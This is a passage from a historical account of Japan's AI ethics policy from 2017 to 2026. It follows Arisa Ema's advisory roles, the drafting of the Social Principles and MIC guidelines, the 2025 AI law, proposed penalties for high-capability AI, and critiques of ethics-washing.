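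The principles were soft law, like MIC's guidelines. On 27 November the newspaper *Nikkei* reported that the council wanted to hold companies accountable for AI and was considering legislation. Sudoh opened the December meeting by denying the report. He said the principles were non-binding, and that another paper's headline about using AI rather than regulating it described the council's position better.

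The report had worried companies, and members went through the draft looking for anything a reader might take for a legal duty. Fukuoka objected to a passage saying that people should have a real say in how AI systems use their personal data, because he thought it went further than European law. Ohya, one of the drafters, replied that he had deliberately written "involvement" rather than "control" or "consent", and had meant something much weaker than the European rules. But Urakawa said his company was planning internal rules close to the European standard.

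The draft principle on fairness required data to be as complete and fair as possible. Urakawa said that ordinary companies could then build almost nothing, because real data always has gaps. Yutaka Kidawara, of a national communications research institute, asked whether his institute's speech recognition system would have to handle every dialect if it handled one. He suggested judging fairness in relation to what a system was designed to do. The final text does so by requiring fair treatment of people within the "design concept" of AI, and it does not require complete data.

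Ohya asked to change the rule on explanations. He said a duty to explain how a system operates would suggest that companies had to reveal its internal workings, and he preferred a duty to explain how they made sure its results were appropriate. Nakagawa agreed, because he doubted that anyone could explain the workings in a way people would understand. The final text follows Ohya's version, which is more practical for developers. Under it, however, a person refused a loan may learn how the bank checks its system without learning why the loan was refused.

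The members also disagreed about how to refer to human rights. The December draft referred to rights guaranteed by the Constitution of Japan, which Kitano thought too narrow for an international document. Ohya proposed "the constitution and international norms". Fukuoka preferred to mention only human rights, since a repressive country could write a repressive constitution. The final text used Ohya's wording.

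These late changes came mostly from lawyers and people who built or used AI systems, and they made the principles easier for companies to accept. Ema's request for dialogue remained after the same revision, perhaps partly because it required little of any particular company.

Officials planned to publish the draft for public comment and finish the principles by March. They also moved the council under a more senior body, a strategy council of ministers chaired by the chief cabinet secretary, to tie the principles to the government's AI strategy. The reconstituted council met on 28 February 2019, and the attendance list does not include Ema. The government adopted the Social Principles the following month. Ema later attended the council's meeting on 24 December 2020, according to 内閣府's *人間中心の AI 社会原則会議（令和２年度 第１回）議事要旨* (2020).

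## Later posts, later rules and the dispute over influence, 2019 to 2026

Ema joined the AI governance committee that works under the MIC Conference in 2018. In 2020 she joined a Ministry of Justice council on AI and, according to her website, rejoined the Cabinet Office council, whose roster still listed her in April 2023. In May 2023, as generative AI was spreading, the government formed an AI Strategy Council. Matsuo chaired it, and Ema was one of its eight members. All eight later joined a sixteen-member expert panel, which first met in September 2025 and advises on the national AI plan.

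She also advised the World Health Organization on AI and health from 2019 to 2021. In 2020 she joined a working group on the future of work at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, and in 2023 she became a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. The UN body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in 2024. *AI セーフティ ファクトシート 2025* (2026), a factsheet from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), lists the report among the main international texts.

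No other AIR member seems to have had a comparable policy career. Hattori, Kukita, Osawa and Honda are not on the AI Strategy Council, the expert panel or MIC's rosters of 7 August 2026. On that date the governance committee had thirty-two members, including Ema and several people who had worked on the 2017 guidelines: Hirano, Ohya, Takahashi, Nakagawa, Nishida and Kondo. Sudoh still chaired the main MIC Conference, to which Ema did not belong.

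It is unclear whether AIR still meets. JST's funding for its values project ended in March 2020, and the group does not appear in the later rosters. On a newer version of her website, which lists awards up to 2025, Ema says that she organises an interdisciplinary research group but does not name it. The posts she held after 2019 are therefore only weak evidence about AIR.

### From two sets of guidelines to one

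MIC published its AI Utilization Guidelines in August 2019. They were the counterpart to the draft development guidelines and covered people who use AI or provide services with it. The ten principles kept most of the 2017 list and added data quality, fairness and "proper utilization". Controllability was no longer a separate principle, although proper utilization included the possibility of human intervention. The guidelines were also based on diversity and sustainability, which were among the three values of the Social Principles but missing from the "basic philosophies" of 2017.

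Neither set of guidelines was binding. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Report 2020* (2020) explains that companies were supposed to write their own AI principles, following the Social Principles and using MIC's two texts for reference. The national AI strategy of June 2019 was similar. In it, the government adopted the Social Principles, promised to remove legal and institutional obstacles to AI, and expected the private sector to comply with the principles in return. Wright calls this a bargain, but the government had no means of making companies comply.

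Some companies wrote principles or set up committees. MIC's 2020 report has chapters on Fujitsu, NTT Data and others, and on the ethics committee of ABEJA, a Tokyo AI company. Ema had sat on ABEJA's committee since 2019, so she was also advising on the corporate self-regulation that the government was relying on.

The MIC Conference reviewed its own two texts in its *Report 2022* (2022) because many more principles and guidelines had appeared in Japan and abroad by then. METI had produced separate guidelines on putting AI principles into practice. The two ministries then merged all three documents into the AI Guidelines for Business, consulted the public in January and February 2024, and presented the guidelines to the AI Strategy Council on 19 April, according to 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024). Ema belonged to MIC's governance committee and METI's study group, which both worked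 on the text, and to the council that received it. These roles gave her more opportunities to influence the text than most members had, but the overview does not attribute any wording to her.

The business guidelines are closer to the Social Principles than to MIC's 2017 text. In the March 2026 edition, the ministries repeat the three values (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) and say that advances in technology have not changed them. They describe their principles as a reworking of the Social Principles that also draws on the OECD's. Collaboration, which MIC placed first in 2017, no longer has its own heading.

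The 2026 edition also reverses the 2017 softening of the controllability principle. Under safety, businesses should again ensure that humans can control their systems, with regular and objective monitoring where a system's nature and use require it. The guidelines are still soft law, so companies are free to ignore the stronger wording. The main sanction in them is a warning that a company may lose business if the public finds its efforts inadequate.

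According to a secretariat presentation from March 2026, MIC's governance committee now does most of the ministry's work on updates, and the main conference approves them. Officials share the secretariat with a contractor, the consultancy PwC. Ema attended the joint meeting on 12 March 2026, less than three weeks before the new edition came out, according to 総務省's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第 32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第 30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026).

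### The AI law and its guideline

Japan's AI law passed in May 2025 and came fully into force on 1 September. It has twenty-eight articles and no penalties, and only Article 7 is really directed at companies, as the law firm One Asia Lawyers noted in August 2026. Miho Naganuma, an NEC representative on the expert panel, described the companies' obligation as a duty to cooperate with the government. The state can investigate and offer guidance and advice.

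Article 13 provides for a guideline on the proper development and use of AI. Ministers adopted it on 19 December 2025 as the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025). They based it expressly on the Social Principles of 2019 and listed ten "main elements". Nine of these are the seven Social Principles, with fairness, accountability and transparency now counted separately. The tenth is safety, which was one of MIC's principles in 2017.

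Like the Social Principles, the guideline covers the state as well as companies. Under it, each ministry should appoint an official responsible for AI governance, and the government should keep the basis for its decisions as clear as possible when it uses AI. The guideline does not repeat the call for open dialogue that the Cabinet Office council added in 2018 after Ema's requests. The closest equivalent is a policy that people affected by AI, including those who do not use it, should take an active part in governing it. AIR had practised something similar, but the idea is common in international texts on AI.

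The guideline is voluntary and leaves organisations to decide what conduct is appropriate given their size, their role and the risks. The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a business lobby, still objected. In its *Submission of Comments on the “Draft Guidelines”* (2025), it complained that the public had only about a week to comment and warned, as it had in 2017, that excessive requirements could hold back research.

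### Ema's part in the national AI plan

The law also required a national AI plan. According to the minutes of the expert panel's first meeting, on 19 September 2025, Ema asked for changes to the outline. She wanted it to include the dignity of each individual, and wanted those who design and run AI systems to take care that biased data did not further disadvantage vulnerable people. The outline's slogan was to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Ema asked for the word "trustworthy" to be added. She argued that Japan had earned trust abroad by mediating between the American emphasis on innovation and the European emphasis on regulation.

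A later draft still had the slogan as a chapter heading, without the extra word. But the plan the cabinet approved on 23 December was subtitled "Revitalizing Japan through 'Trustworthy AI'", in the translation by the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026). MIC's 2026 white paper describes the policy under the law and the plan as preserving a human-centred AI society that respects individual dignity, while pursuing "trustworthy AI".

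Both of Ema's terms appear there, but this is weaker evidence than the 2018 minutes, because officials already used those words and other members were making similar arguments. Dignity had been one of the Social Principles' values since 2019, and MIC had used "trustworthy" in the theme of its reports since 2020. Another panel member, the law professor Naoto Ikegai, also spoke about trustworthy AI at the September meeting. Yuko Harayama, who had chaired the Cabinet Office's first advisory board on AI, asked the government to hold on to the idea of a human-centred society.

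### Penalties in the draft of November 2026

The cabinet adopted a second plan on 14 July 2026, in which it promised to keep the AI law under constant review. The expert panel had agreed in June to set up a working group on the rules. On 11 November a Cabinet Office working group discussed a draft under which the government could order companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of capability to take safety measures, with penalties for not complying, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

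An outline followed on 18 November. 日本時事新聞 reported that it covers high-performance AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with weapons such as chemical, biological or nuclear arms. Providers, including foreign ones, would have to take safety measures and report to the government. They would face penalties only for failing to report or disobeying an order, not for lacking safety measures. On 27 November a government AI strategy panel outlined a bill along these lines (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties*, 2026). The bill was still a proposal in early December.

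If it passes, Japan's AI law will include penalties for the first time, ten years after MIC ruled out treating its guidelines as a step towards regulation. The new duties would apply to a narrow class of dangerous systems. Fairness, dignity, literacy and most of the other Social Principles would remain voluntary.

### Whether Japan shaped the OECD principles

Wright's study covers Japanese policy on AI ethics from 2014 to 2023. He read official reports and policy documents and, in 2021, interviewed three unnamed members of the panels in English for about an hour each. All three said that MIC's two sets of guidelines and the Social Principles had helped set the international agenda, and had influenced the OECD's AI principles of May 2019 in particular. The G20 modelled its own principles on the OECD's that June, under Japan's presidency.

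The government has made much the same claim. The MIC Conference wrote in the Utilization Guidelines that "Japan has led international discussions on the principles of AI". In the 2026 business guidelines, the ministries still trace Japan's contribution back to Takamatsu.

The dates support part of this. Takaichi made her proposal to the G7 three years before the OECD adopted its principles, MIC had published its draft development guidelines by July 2017, and Japanese delegates presented the guidelines at OECD, G7 and G20 meetings. The Social Principles preceded the OECD's by only two months, though the council had been discussing them since 2018. The final Utilization Guidelines came out three months after the OECD's principles, so only the draft principles of July 2018 could have influenced them.

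Japan's influence on the wording is much harder to show. One interviewee told Wright that the MIC Conference had combined existing principles from foreign sources, including the IEEE and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. Another said that the Cabinet Office council had also compared and synthesised international texts, and Wright found close comparisons with the European Commission's ethics guidelines in the council's minutes. Any resemblance between the Japanese and OECD texts may therefore come from these shared sources.

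The same council member said that the Social Principles contained no specifically Japanese values. The council left such values out so that both the United States and China could accept the principles. This leaves little that anyone could recognise as Japanese in a later document. MIC's most distinctive principle, on collaboration between networked systems, is not among the OECD's five.

The entry in the OECD's online catalogue of national policies, *Social Principles of Human-centric AI* (2025), lists the principles as active and non-binding and does not mention any influence on the OECD's own principles. This omission does not settle the matter, because a catalogue entry, first submitted by a national contact point in 2025, would not be expected to include a drafting history.

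The claim that Japan raised the subject early among the G7 governments and kept contributing to the talks is credible. The stronger claim, that the OECD adopted Japanese ideas, rests mainly on the word of three people who had helped write the Japanese texts. Wright thinks the government cared less about the content than about being seen to lead, perhaps above all by people in Japan. He mentions AIR only in a note and does not connect it with the OECD.

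### The charge of ethics-washing

Wright applies the term "ethics-washing" to Japan as a whole. Critics use it to accuse companies and governments of adopting ethical principles to put off regulation. He argues that the principles sound universal but leave key terms undefined, and that no one enforces them. In his view, they place the dangers of AI in an imagined future, which lets engineers carry on as before and leaves present discrimination unaddressed. He points to the small share of women on the panels, and to a government research programme with goals for 2050 whose nine managers were all Japanese men.

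He also objects to the idea of an AI-Ready Society, because it requires society to adapt to the technology rather than the reverse. He does not regard Japan as unique, since many governments have avoided regulating AI for fear of slowing innovation. He had worked with two members of the Cabinet Office council, Nakagawa and Ohya, whom he thanks as colleagues on a joint British and Japanese research project.

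MIC's own documents support the charge in one respect. According to the 2020 report, companies should write AI principles "to eliminate people's anxiety about AI and promote efforts to build trust", since public anxiety might hinder the technology's progress. Reducing anxiety is a reasonable aim if the systems are safe, but making it the stated purpose of an ethical code treats public concern as an obstacle, much as Wright says JSAI did after the dispute over its journal cover.

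The claim that officials ignored present harms is too broad. The 2017 guidelines dealt with biased training data, which was already a problem. The 2020 report includes a lawyer's review of the Rikunabi case, in which a Japanese recruitment site had sold employers predictions about which students would turn down job offers. But some of the gaps Wright describes have lasted. According to the minutes of the expert panel's June 2026 meeting, Ikegai told the panel that the draft of the second AI plan had too little on gender-based violence and minorities compared with discussions in Europe and the United States.

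Defenders of the panels can answer that binding rules were not available in 2017 or 2019. Soft law let the computer scientists and lawyers on MIC's committee agree on a text despite their dispute over controllability. It also made agreement between countries easier, and more than fifty governments, including those of the United States and China, have accepted the G20 principles. The legal scholar Souichirou Kozuka, whom Wright cites, calls the Japanese method "state-induced self-regulation" and notes that the government uses it in other areas of science and technology. The principles also lasted, and six years later ministers based the guideline under the AI law on them.

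This is a good defence of the decision to start with soft law, but it is less convincing about what came next, because the 2025 guideline was voluntary too. The penalties proposed in 2026 are for the misuse of very capable systems and would do little about the discrimination that concerns Wright. The principles have lasted and spread, but there is little sign that they have led to enforceable rules on the subjects they cover. It is harder to say whether they delayed such rules, since nobody knows what Japan would have done without them.

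### Ema on the role of social scientists

The last part of Wright's criticism concerns people like Ema and draws partly on the 2021 article she wrote with Mikami, Minari and Yoshizawa. They warned that the government could co-opt STS and other social sciences to serve its innovation policy. Japan had just brought the humanities and social sciences into that policy, but the government's science council saw their job as helping "to smoothly promote practical use of R&D results in society". The four scholars thought this reflected a "deficit model", in which the public resists a technology because it does not understand it. They wanted social scientists to contribute through critical engagement. Ema had been considering the problem since at least 2018, when she gave a conference paper called "What is the Role of an STS Researcher?"

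Her remarks on the expert panel show how hard it is to keep to that position while advising the government. On 9 April 2026, according to the minutes, she urged the government to include philosophers, anthropologists and other scholars in its discussions of AI, as the European Union and Singapore had done. One reason she gave was that concerns about ethics, fairness and culture were making companies hesitate over AI. Without a place to work through these concerns, she said, companies might never get beyond trials. This comes close to the role she and her co-authors had criticised, in which social scientists help get a technology adopted.

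Ema may have chosen an argument that would appeal to a panel on growth and investment. In June she was more critical. The government had by then received about 9,000 public comments on the draft plan, though Fukuoka, another member, suspected that bots had written many of them. Ema said that citizens and industry had raised concerns about human rights and the environment, and that the government should commit clearly to dialogue with the public. She also wanted the plan to make clear who would be responsible when AI caused harm. She said that a companion strategy for AI in particular sectors leaned towards the economy and innovation, and that in public services and care it should consider fairness, human rights and justice as well as productivity.
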